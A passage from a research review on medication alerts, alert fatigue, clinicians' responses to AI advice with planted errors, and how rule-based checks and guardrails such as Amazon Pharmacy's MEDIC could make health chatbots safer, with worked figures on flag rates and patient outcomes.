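| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

In Boston primary care, reviewers judged about two-thirds of prescribing alert overrides appropriate. At Penda, by contrast, the advice was mostly sound, and the panel rarely accepted a reason for departing from it. The Penda clinicians had seen the advice, because they had to acknowledge each red alert before continuing. Reducing false flags may therefore not be enough to make people act on the real ones.

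The 91.8% is not a positive predictive value, because advice can be safe and appropriate even when the clinician's original plan was fine and the alert added little. Njeri said she found the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. The panel may also have judged harshly. For example, a clinician who orders two of three recommended tests because the patient can't pay for the third has only partly followed the advice, but may have made a good decision.

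It is hard to predict whether patients would respond better than these clinicians did. A red alert at Penda flags a decision that the clinician has just made and may already have explained to the patient. In testing, Penda found that clinicians were uncomfortable going back on what they had told a patient. A patient reading a chatbot's draft has no decision of their own to defend, so they should find a warning easier to accept. But they also lack the training to notice when a warning is missing.

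### Clinicians who review AI advice with planted errors

In AI Consult, a model checks what a person writes. Several recent experiments tested the reverse by giving clinicians model-written advice in which the researchers had planted errors.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a study of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six fictional cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course had not prepared them well enough to catch the errors.

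A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added flags to a similar test. It gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on benchmarks, and an accuracy score and traffic light for each recommendation. The accuracy score averaged scores from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

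This result is encouraging for flags on model output, but the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could account for the gain. Errors were also far more common than they would be in most real use. If they had been rare, most warnings might have been false, and the physicians could have learned to ignore the traffic light.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested flags on real errors in model-written summaries of medical records. A second model scores each sentence, and the system highlights claims in the summary that the record doesn't support and important sentences in the record that the summary left out. The team sets the thresholds so that only a chosen share of errors should go unflagged, which gives readers a measured limit on missed errors that few checks offer. Among summaries of hospital stays, 12.5% still contained at least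 one unsupported sentence without a flag, which a reader who checked only the highlighted text would miss.

In a small test with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the share of omissions that the clinicians themselves found rose from 50.4% to 60.3% with the flags, but the change was not statistically significant. The paper also reports a figure of 79.0%, which appears to include omissions that the system highlighted but the clinician did not report. The gap suggests that readers can miss errors even when they are highlighted. The number of highlights may be part of the problem, because for hospital stays the system highlighted 62% of the sentences in the original record as possible omissions.

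*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it says omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A rule can help with predictable omissions, such as a missing warning about warfarin in advice about Bactrim.

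Clinicians don't always copy what a model suggests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real consultations, compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it could also mean that the physicians paid little attention to the chatbot.

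### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested rule-based flags on a model's output. The flags in *CARE* and in the traffic-light trial came from other models. We also found no experiment that varied how often such flags appeared. The studies listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people respond to AI errors, include tests of disclaimers, highlighting, explanations and descriptions of where an AI tends to fail, but these vary what a warning contains rather than how many warnings people see.

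A useful experiment would show people chatbot answers with and without a rule-based check, and randomly vary how many safe answers the check flags. It would also include dangerous answers that no rule covers, such as the one about ciprofloxacin. Researchers could then measure whether people act on correct flags and whether they still notice unflagged dangers.

Testing this at realistic rates would be expensive, which may be one reason for the gap. At the rates in the earlier example, people would have to read about 32,000 answers to encounter 200 dangerous ones that weren't flagged. Researchers can make errors more common to save money, but participants will then see more correct flags than real users would, and find more errors when they check unflagged answers. A chatbot company could instead run the experiment during normal use and replace each dangerous answer with a corrected one as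 soon as the user had responded. It would have to tell users about the test without revealing which answers were wrong, and make sure everyone saw the correction before leaving the conversation.

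## Cutting the number of flags without losing the dangerous ones

Hospitals have spent years trying to show prescribers fewer alerts, and most of their methods could also work for checks around a chatbot. The removed alerts are easy to count, but few studies have tried to find out whether any of them were needed, which is much harder.

### Removing low-value rules

The simplest method is to switch off or narrow rules, because a few faults often cause many of the inappropriate flags. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* reports that two pharmacists reviewed 647 alerts, most of them graded as highly severe, and judged the content of 112 (17.3%) inappropriate. Four patterns accounted for 83 of the 112. One was a warning about excess potassium from products that contain very little of it, and another was about low-dose aspirin for patients with reduced kidney function.

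Even a thorough clean-up can leave a lot of alerts. *Differences, Opportunities, and Strategies in Drug Alert Optimization* (Saiyed, Davis and Kaelber, 2019) describes two US health systems. CaroMont Health in North Carolina switched off alerts of moderate or undetermined severity, several kinds of dose alert, and alerts between drugs in the same order set (a prepared bundle of orders that doctors and pharmacists have already reviewed). It also switched off alerts for two injections that had triggered them on nearly every order because the hospital's standard doses differed from those in the database. Alerts fell from 58 to 51 per 100 drug orders. MetroHealth in Ohio, which concentrated on dose alerts, still had 38 per 100 afterwards.

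Saiyed and colleagues report that CaroMont removed 9% of its alerts, but their own counts, 179,247 before and 148,763 after, give 17%. Part of that drop came from a fall in orders, so the 12% drop in alerts per order is the better measure. They did not check whether the missing alerts harmed patients. CaroMont's alerts about drugs in pregnancy fell from 1,603 to 199. The view that the suppressed kinds of alert had little value rested on a committee's judgement, not patient data.

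A higher acceptance rate isn't enough evidence either, because the rate can rise while prescribers act on fewer alerts. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, includes a hospital study in which acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9% after staff suppressed interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The review lists 19,217 and 4,461 alerts, apparently before and after the change. If so, prescribers accepted about 400 alerts before and 170 after. Unless the second period was much shorter, they were acting on fewer than half as many alerts.

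### The Dutch intensive care trial

The best test of a shorter list of alerts comes from nine intensive care units (ICUs) in the Netherlands. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for it. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists rated drug pairs from the national database, first in a questionnaire and then at a meeting. The panel counted a pair as high-risk if doctors should always avoid it or if it needed monitoring beyond the ICU's routine. The software then gave alerts for those pairs and stopped giving them for pairs the panel had rejected.

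The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually gets the change and a random draw decides the order. One unit switched each month. With only three units, it would look like this:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | Usual practice | Tailored alerts | Tailored alerts | Tailored alerts |
| Unit B | Usual practice | Usual practice | Tailored alerts | Tailored alerts |
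| Unit C | Usual practice | Usual practice | Usual practice | Tailored alerts |

Researchers can compare each unit with its own earlier months and with units that have not yet switched. Bakker and colleagues chose this design because they thought it unethical to take alerts away from units that already used them. Its main weakness is that the months with tailored alerts come later on average, so a general improvement over the year can look like an effect of the tailoring unless the analysis adjusts for it.

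*The Lancet* published the results of the trial, which included 9,887 patients, in 2024. Patients treated under the tailored system received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 35.6 for the others. After adjustment for differences between units and between patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). The raw reduction was larger, at 26%, probably because units that gave fewer risky combinations anyway contributed more patients to the tailored group.

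This is good evidence that a short, well-chosen list of alerts can work, but the trial did more than remove alerts. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so they gained some. The plan also gave every unit training and two reports comparing its drug combinations with those of other units.

The main outcome covered only drug pairs on the high-risk list, so it can't measure harm from pairs whose alerts the panel had switched off. It also counted combinations rather than injuries. Because a doctor may have a good reason to give a risky pair and watch the patient closely, the plan also listed monitoring, length of stay and adverse drug events as outcomes.

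According to Medical Xpress (2024), the team published a list of pairs that need an alert in intensive care and a list of pairs that don't. A chatbot developer should not copy the second list. A pair may be on it because ICU staff monitor their patients continuously, which nobody does for a patient at home.

### Ranking by severity and passive display

A hospital can make an alert less intrusive instead of removing it, as the Leuven hospital does with its three levels. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* describes a large retrospective study in which prescribers accepted more alerts at higher severity levels. In another study, acceptance rose when a hospital ranked its interaction alerts by severity and interrupted prescribers with some of them. Acceptance ranged from 2.0% to 52.4%. The hospital made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Only nine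 of the 31 studies that measured acceptance tested a deliberate change.

Passive display saves time, but people may never read the flag, so it suits dangers that do little harm if overlooked. The ranking can also be wrong for a particular patient, because the database grades the drug pair in general. In a chatbot, a passive flag could be a note below the answer that the user can open, but that would be too weak a warning for Bactrim and warfarin.

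### Adding patient facts to the rule

A rule can fire less often without missing more dangerous cases if it uses a fact that separates them from safe ones. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) looked for such a fact in 101,492 allergy alerts from one Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the same drug before, and the team suggests that the software could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts.

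The lower figure, 52%, is much safer because it covers patients who received the drug after the hospital had recorded the allergy. The other 18% had received it only before then, and that dose may have caused the recorded reaction. Even the 52% is uncertain, because a record that a nurse gave a drug doesn't show that the patient tolerated it. Nobody has yet tested what happens when the software suppresses these alerts.

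Showing patient facts in an alert is different from using them to decide whether the alert fires. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* covers a randomized trial in which prescribers accepted fewer alerts about drugs that raise potassium when the alerts also displayed the patient's potassium level. A normal result may have reassured them, rightly or wrongly.

### Sending flags to pharmacists

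*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles to find which designs prescribers accept most. Pop-ups shown to prescribers had the lowest average acceptance, at 38.7%, compared with 61.6% for advice that reached them in other ways. Adding severity levels, offering shortcuts for common corrections and requiring prescribers to give reasons did not clearly improve the pop-ups. The only change that seemed to help was sending alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber.

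That conclusion depends on very few studies. The comparison included 15 pop-up systems and seven alternatives. Only four of the alternatives used pharmacists, and Hussain and colleagues singled those four out by looking at a graph. The pharmacists' alerts also concerned areas such as antibiotic choice and kidney dosing, where doctors may already expect a pharmacist's advice.

The review also found that acceptance rates depend on how researchers measure them. Three studies measured acceptance both by counting clicks in the pop-up and by searching patients' records for a later change. Rates from the records were about twice as high on average. If a doctor dismisses a pop-up but lowers the dose an hour later, only the record search counts the alert as accepted. But the record search also counts changes the doctor would have made anyway.

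Pharmacists can remove many false flags. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study of PharmaCheck in which filtering by pharmacists raised the positive predictive value from 20.1% to 71%. This increase doesn't show how many real dangers they filtered out, and pharmacists still have to spend time reviewing the false flags. They also complain that too many alerts are irrelevant (Drug Topics, 2026).

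Reviewing every flag could be impractical for a large chatbot. The check in the earlier example flags 627 of every 10,000 answers. If the chatbot gave a million health answers a day and each flag took three minutes to review, the company would need about 390 reviewers working eight hours a day. It could afford to have people review only the flags raised by the most serious rules.

### Filtering by past outcomes

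Another method is to check how often harm followed when past patients received a drug pair, and switch off the rule for that pair if it rarely did. *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Chazard, Boudry and colleagues, 2021) tried this with 4,047 hospital stays in France, Denmark and Bulgaria, all by patients taking warfarin or a related blood thinner. The outcome was an INR of 5 or more, or 1.5 or less. INR is a blood test result that rises as clotting slows, and it should be between 2 and 3 for most patients on these drugs.

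None of the drugs significantly raised the risk that its rule predicted. Starting 18 of them appeared to lower the risk, and another 47 made no significant difference. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was among the 47, so a filter based on these results alone would remove the rule used in the warfarin example.

The way the team compared patients probably explains much of this. For patients who took both drugs, it counted only test results from the period when they took them together and the few days after. For the others, it counted results from their whole time on the blood thinner. A shorter period gives fewer chances to record an abnormal result, which would explain why every significant result pointed towards lower risk. Doctors may also have reduced the dose or tested the blood more often because they knew about the interaction. In that case, a filter would remove a warning that had helped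 prevent harm. Chazard and colleagues don't question the pharmacology, but they argue that hospitals should also use local outcome data when choosing alerts.

A related method flags whatever looks unusual compared with past patients. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), between 25% and 66% of its alerts were correct, depending on how unusual the case was. The paper compares this favourably with drug alerts, but it counts every overridden drug alert as false, and many of them are correct. The method was tested only on old records, so nobody saw or acted on the alerts.

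### Language models as filters

A language model can read notes that a rule can't, so it could recognise when a flag doesn't apply. HELIOT, the allergy system from De Vito and colleagues, works this way. The model classifies the patient's past reaction and its severity, and a fixed table then determines whether the doctor gets an interruptive alert, a passive one or none. On 1,000 synthetic cases, HELIOT with GPT-4o issued 429 interruptive alerts, compared with the team's estimate of 959 for a traditional system. HELIOT missed none of the 133 life-threatening cases.

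With 133 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 2%. A bigger problem is the synthetic notes, which scripts generated from templates. The team also tested 162 real patients, but all of them had received safe prescriptions, so that test could show false alarms but not missed dangers.

*Veritas-RPM* (2026) tested a group of model-based agents that suppress false alerts from patients' home monitors. It reports that the system correctly resolved 83.7% of simulated false alerts. A system that suppressed every alert would score 100% on that measure, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous alerts the system would suppress. The system also had to decide every case itself and could not refer doubtful ones to a person.

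A study that uses an existing rule-based checker as its answer key counts it as a miss when a model rightly ignores a trivial interaction that the checker flags. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with such a checker in intensive care.

Normand and colleagues provide the most useful figures, although their study was not designed to test a filter. Fixed prescribing rules had flagged 73 of their patients, and clinicians confirmed that 52 needed a change. The model found some problem in all 52 but identified the one the rule had caught in only 43. A filter that kept a flag only when the model identified the same danger would therefore have suppressed nine of the 52 real flags (17%). If the model had instead explained each flag, the doctors of some of those nine patients might have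 read about the wrong problem.

Using a model to filter flags brings back the uncertainty that the rules were meant to remove. In Temporal's design, a rule could make a model's verdict stricter but never more lenient. With a filter, a rule can fire correctly and the user may still not see the flag, because a model classified it as unimportant. This is most dangerous when the same model wrote the draft. If it suggested Bactrim because it wrongly treated a short course as safe with warfarin, it may dismiss the flag for the same reason.

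Filters can still be useful. Suppose one removes 80% of the false flags in the earlier example and wrongly suppresses 5% of the real ones. The 137 real and 490 false flags become 130 and 98, so the share that are real rises from 22% to 57%. If people used to act on half of the real flags, they now have to act on 53% for the check to stop as many dangerous answers as before. If the filter wrongly suppresses 17% of the real flags, they have to act on about 60%. People might well do that when fewer of the flags they see are false, but none of these studies measured whether they do.

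A developer can limit the damage by having the model supply facts and a written rule decide what to do with them. For example, the model could report that the patient's doctor has approved a drug combination and arranged a blood test, and the rule could then replace the warning with a reminder about the test. The model can still get a fact wrong, but the log will show which fact led the rule to remove the warning. For the most serious rules, a developer can prevent the model from suppressing the flag at all.

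### What to log for each rule

An overall count of flags hides which rules are causing the trouble, so a team should record three figures for each rule.

In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026), seven of 40 rule branches produced all 1,285 alerts. The other 33 may cover rare dangers or depend on facts the software never receives. Saiyed and colleagues recommend running new alerts silently at first.

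The **action rate** is the share of flags that lead someone to change a decision, and a team should track it over time. *Reducing the receipt of contraindicated medications in patients with Parkinson disease* describes an alert that nearly halved the use of harmful drugs in its first three months but had a much smaller effect in the next nine. Pharmacists were also more involved in the early months, so the alert may not account for all of the early drop.

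Reviewers have to read some of the answers that the rule did not flag. A random sample will contain very few dangerous ones, so they should start with likely misses, such as answers that mention a blood thinner and an antibiotic but triggered no flag. They should also read a sample of the flags that a filter suppressed.

Suppose a rule fires whenever a chatbot suggests ibuprofen to someone who takes blood pressure tablets. It fires 2,000 times in three months, and users act on 10% of the flags. Reviewers read 200 flags and find that four (2%) are real. All four concern users with kidney disease, who account for 12 of the 200 flags. The team estimates that acting on a real flag prevents 20 times as much harm as acting on a false one causes, and that the burden of reading any flag is a tenth of the harm from acting on a false one. Under the threshold formula given earlier, at least 9.5% of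 flags must be real.

The net benefit, with the harm from acting on one false flag as the unit, is:

```
flags × (action rate × (20 × share real − share false) − 0.1)
```

| | Current rule | Only users with kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in three months | 2,000 | 120 |
| Real flags in the sample | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Net benefit | −316 | +60 |

The team should therefore narrow the rule instead of retiring it. None of the 188 sampled flags that the narrower rule would drop pointed to a real problem, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of up to about 1.6%. At that rate, the narrower rule would lose 30 real warnings every three months, and users would have acted on about three of them. The team can estimate the rate more precisely by keeping the old version running, without showing its warnings to users, and reviewing more of its flags.

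The decision also depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If acting on a real flag prevented 200 times as much harm as acting on a false one caused, the threshold would fall to about 1%. The original rule would then be worth keeping if the team could not narrow it.

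## Whether medication alerts have reduced harm to patients

Alerts often change what doctors prescribe, but far fewer studies have shown that they prevent injuries. Researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. For an alert about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, they are:

- how often doctors cancel or change the order (changed prescriptions);
- how many patients still get the combination when they shouldn't, or get it without the blood tests they need (medication errors);
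- how many patients bleed (injuries).

A changed prescription doesn't always mean an error was prevented, because the doctor may have had a good reason for the original order. Most medication errors also don't injure anyone. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of six hospitals in which about 20% of medication errors led to an injury.

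### Errors can fall much more than injuries

In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998) measured errors and injuries before and after a large US hospital introduced computer ordering. They counted serious errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient.

| Events per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
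| All serious errors that reached patients | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |
| Errors that could have caused an injury but didn't | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| Errors that caused an injury | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |

The 17% fall in injuries could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.37). About 86% of the total drop came from errors that had injured nobody. The study may have been too small to detect a real fall in injuries, or the software may have been better at stopping the less dangerous errors.

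*The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* (Steele, Eisert and colleagues, 2005) cites another study by Bates's team, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which found that errors other than missed doses fell by 81%. Most of that fall came in the first period after the change, but the rate of drug injuries of all kinds barely changed in that period (14.7 per 1,000 patient-days before and 14.9 after). It fell to 9.6 by the last period. The new software also caused errors, including 178 potassium chloride dose errors before staff redesigned the ordering screens.

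AHRQ PSNet describes a study of hospitalized children in which serious errors fell after the hospital introduced computer ordering, but injuries from drugs did not. Dosing errors, the most common kind in children, did not fall either, even though the software had features designed to prevent them.

### The 2025 review of alerts

In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing. Prescribing improved in 58 of them (84%). Only ten or eleven measured patient outcomes (the abstract and text differ), and seven of those found a benefit.

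| | Randomized trials | Before-and-after and time-series studies |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 13 | 56 |
| Found better prescribing | 8 (62%) | 50 (89%) |
| Measured patient outcomes | 3 | 8 |
| Found better patient outcomes | 2 | 5 |

Weak controls could explain much of the difference between 62% and 89%. Suppose a hospital introduces an alert against unnecessary antibiotics in March. If 30% of patients got antibiotics in the winter months before and 20% in the spring months after, the end of the flu season could explain the drop even if the alert did nothing. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomized studies accounted for the season, and only 29 clearly had similar patients before and after. Hospitals may also introduce an alert after an unusually bad period, when prescribing would probably have improved anyway. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a disappointing before-and-after comparison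 than a disappointing trial.

With only 13 randomized trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 86%. Trials can also understate the benefit of alerts if doctors learn from them and then treat patients in the control group better.

Only some of the seven studies with better patient outcomes measured injuries. One found fewer serious adverse drug events, one found fewer falls, and one found less kidney damage. Two found shorter stays, including the Dutch intensive care trial. The other two found a lower risk of injury and fewer lengthened QTc intervals. The listed benefits did not include fewer deaths.

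Bell and colleagues also count the near hard stop in Philadelphia and the antibiotic reminder in Greece as prescribing successes, despite the treatment delays and the rise in wound infections.

The kind of alert also matters. Among studies where Bell and colleagues could separate the kinds, 8 of 9 found an improvement from formulary alerts, but only 5 of 10 found one from drug-interaction alerts, which the warfarin rule is based on. Formulary alerts steer doctors towards a hospital's preferred drugs, often for reasons other than safety. Bell and colleagues conclude that better prescribing benefits patients, but elsewhere they call the effect on patient outcomes unclear, which fits the evidence better.

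Results outside hospitals are less encouraging. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* (Lampe, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies from primary care and nursing homes. Nine of the 15 studies whose main outcome was about prescribing or clinicians' responses found a significant effect, compared with one of the five whose main outcome was about harm. That one appears to be a trial that measured patients' estimated risk of injury, not actual injuries. Harm is rarer than bad prescribing, so some of the other four studies may have missed a real benefit.

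### Computer ordering and preventable injuries

Nuckols and colleagues combined studies that compared computerized medication ordering with paper ordering in hospitals. Across 16 studies, computerized ordering was associated with 54% fewer medication errors (risk ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60). Six of those studies also counted preventable adverse drug events, which were 53% less frequent with computerized ordering (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). All six found a decrease, which makes this the best evidence that such systems protect patients. But 13 of the 16 studies were simple before-and-after comparisons.

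These figures combine the effect of alerts with that of computer ordering itself, which gets rid of bad handwriting and makes doctors fill in the drug, dose and frequency. The risk ratio for errors was 0.51 in the four studies where the software had no decision support and 0.44 in the 12 where it did, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, decision support cut the remaining errors by only about 14%. All six studies that counted injuries used software with decision support, so they can't show how many injuries the ordering screens would have prevented by themselves.

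Two of the studies found more errors after the change but significantly fewer preventable injuries. Nuckols and colleagues suggest that the software created fairly harmless new errors, such as duplicate orders, while preventing more dangerous ones. It may also have made errors easier to detect.

### A trial that measured kidney damage

A large randomized trial shows that an alert can change prescriptions without clearly helping patients. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, enrolled 5,060 hospital patients whose kidney function had suddenly dropped. All were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that may harm the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs or acid-reducing drugs (proton pump inhibitors). For half of the patients, software showed clinicians an alert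 about the drugs.

Clinicians stopped at least one of the drugs within a day for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% of the other patients, a clear difference. Within 14 days, 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the others had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. That difference could be due to chance (risk ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.01).

The alert changed the decision for only about five patients in every 100. Even if stopping a drug halved a patient's risk, five changed decisions would prevent only about 0.65 bad outcomes per 100 patients, far too few for this trial to detect. The observed difference was 2.2 per 100. If it was real, most of it probably came from other things clinicians did after seeing the alert.

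The results also differed by drug. Guidelines are clearest about stopping the painkillers, but clinicians already stopped them for 79% of patients without an alert, which left little to improve. The alert had its largest effect on the blood pressure drugs, which clinicians stopped for 71% of patients with an alert and 62% without one. Those patients did no better, though, and experts disagree about whether stopping these drugs helps. Patients on proton pump inhibitors did somewhat better with the alert, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that stopping the drug accounted for only about 11% of that benefit. An alert can fail because clinicians already know the danger, or because the change it recommends doesn't help.

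### The rise in deaths in Pittsburgh

The death rate among children transferred from other hospitals to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh rose after it introduced a commercial computer ordering system throughout the hospital over six days in October 2002. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reports that 39 of 1,394 of these children died (2.8%) in the 13 months before the change, and 36 of 548 (6.6%) in the five months after. Adjusted for other factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

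Delay is the most plausible cause. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) reports that staff could no longer order drugs before a child arrived, because the child wasn't yet in the system. They had no ready-made sets of orders for emergencies, a nurse had to activate each order, and the computer sometimes seemed to freeze. An earlier study at the same hospital had found fewer adverse drug events after the change, so a hospital that counted only drug injuries would have missed a possible rise in deaths.

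Critics replied that the software was only one of several changes. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, point out that the hospital had also moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy and changed staff roles. Winter could also have raised the death rate, but Han and colleagues still found the rise when they compared matching five-month periods. They accepted that their design couldn't prove cause and effect.

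At Seattle Children's Hospital, by contrast, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found that the death rate in intensive care was 4.2% in the 13 months before computer ordering and 3.5% in the 13 months after. Among transferred children it was 9.6% before and 6.3% after. Neither fall was statistically significant, and only 284 children were transfers. Seattle had learned from Pittsburgh's problems. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, it prepared standard sets of orders, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and encouraged doctors and nurses to talk face to face. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, call the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" because the hospitals introduced their systems so differently.

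Friedman (2010) reports that deaths fell by 20% at a third children's hospital, at Stanford, after it introduced computer ordering in 2007. But the hospital had also introduced rapid response teams and changed intensive care staffing, so this result is open to the same objection as Pittsburgh's, that other things changed at the same time. The Pittsburgh result is unusual, though, because only two of the 42 studies of electronic records and deaths in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* found a statistically significant rise.

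None of the three hospitals tested alerts separately, but their results show that a safety system can harm patients by slowing urgent care, even if its rules are correct.

### How alerts can help when doctors override most of them

In the Denver clinic that Steele and colleagues studied, clinicians went ahead with 91.7% of the orders that triggered an alert. The rules compared drugs with patients' laboratory results. They ran silently for 17 weeks and then showed alerts for another 21, so the team could see what clinicians did without alerts.

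The share of orders that clinicians abandoned rose from 5.6% to 10.9% when the alert was about an abnormal result. When the alert was about a missing test, the share of cases in which they ordered the test rose from 43% to 62%. A clinician who orders the test and keeps the drug has used the alert, but this would appear as an override in a log of cancelled orders. Of the patient charts the team reviewed, 12 of 116 from before the alerts showed a probable or definite adverse drug event, compared with 2 of 47 from after, but these numbers are too small to show a benefit.

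Alerts can prevent injuries even when clinicians override most of them. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 orders trigger an alert, 50 of them are dangerous, and one in ten dangerous orders that go ahead injures a patient.

| | No alerts | Alerts, hospital A | Alerts, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders stopped, out of 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Safe orders stopped, out of 950 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
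| Override rate | – | 92% | 92% |
| Injuries | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Both hospitals have the same override rate, but hospital A halves its injuries, while hospital B prevents none and loses 70 safe prescriptions.

A study could easily miss hospital A's benefit. A trial would need about 12,000 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from four injuries to two per 1,000 alerts. The Saudi hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied had about 7,100 interaction alerts a year, so it would need more than three years to produce enough for both groups. If its alerts prevented two injuries per 1,000 alerts, they would prevent about 14 injuries a year.

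### What carries over to checks on a chatbot

Chatbot developers also need to measure harm separately. Showing that a check removes dangerous sentences is like showing that an alert changes prescriptions, and doesn't establish that fewer users are injured. Injuries are harder to measure for a chatbot than in a hospital because the developer rarely has the user's medical records. Chatbot checks could also repeat Pittsburgh's mistake of delaying urgent help, for example by holding back an answer about an overdose while running several rewrites.

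Rule-based checks on chatbots probably will not halve errors and injuries as electronic ordering systems did. Those systems replaced paper with structured orders, and errors fell by about half even where the software gave no alerts. A check on a chatbot adds rules but leaves the text unstructured, so errors in extracting information from it remain.

Hospital alerts also depend on a trained reader. In Denver, the clearest effect was that clinicians ordered missing blood tests. A patient who reads the same warning can only ask someone else for the test, and may not know whether it is urgent. But a chatbot's check can replace a dangerous draft before anyone reads it, so its benefit doesn't have to depend on a busy person accepting an alert. Patients may also have fewer other safeguards. The Philadelphia trial compared the alert with a pharmacist's phone call, which a patient about to take leftover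 tablets doesn't get. A correct flag could therefore prevent more harm at home than in a hospital.

Doctors and models also make different kinds of errors. A doctor who has typed an extra zero or overlooked a test result can recognise the mistake as soon as an alert points it out. A model may repeat a mistake with every user, for example by relying on an outdated guideline, and may generate a justification for it when the user asks about the warning.

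Developers can also correct a repeated error in the model itself, which leaves less for the check to prevent. Hospitals can't do this with hundreds of doctors. Nuckols and colleagues found that computer ordering reduced errors most where errors had been common, and their statistical model predicted an increase where errors had been rare. Part of that pattern may be chance, because a hospital that happens to record many errors in one period will tend to record fewer in the next. Still, a check that prevents a lot of harm with one model may produce mostly false flags with a better one, so developers should measure its benefit again whenever the model changes.

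## Whether rule-based checks make language models safer

Amazon's online pharmacy provides the best-measured example of fixed rules around a language model. Its rules reduced errors mainly by stopping the software from answering difficult cases, which then went to people. Most other tests have combined rules with other safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much the rules contributed.

### Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC

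Doctors' directions for taking a drug often contain abbreviations, jargon or typing errors. A pharmacy technician retypes them in standard wording, and a pharmacist checks the result. A mistake can be fatal, for example if "once weekly" becomes "once daily" for methotrexate, a drug that can stop the body from making blood cells.

Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that suggests the wording to the technician. It works in three steps:

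1. Hundreds of hand-written rules tidy up the doctor's text.
2. A small language model picks out the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency.
3. Ordinary software puts the parts in a fixed order, fills some gaps from a drug catalog and applies five guardrails.

The model therefore never writes the sentence that the patient reads. The team also trained it to copy what the doctor wrote, including mistakes, so that the rules could catch any errors. In a test on 10,000 synthetic directions, it mislabelled six of 160,484 items. Those directions came from the same generator as most of the training data, so real directions are probably harder.

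MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of the five guardrails fires:

| Guardrail | Example |
|---|---|
| A part contradicts the drug catalog | "Apply" for a tablet |
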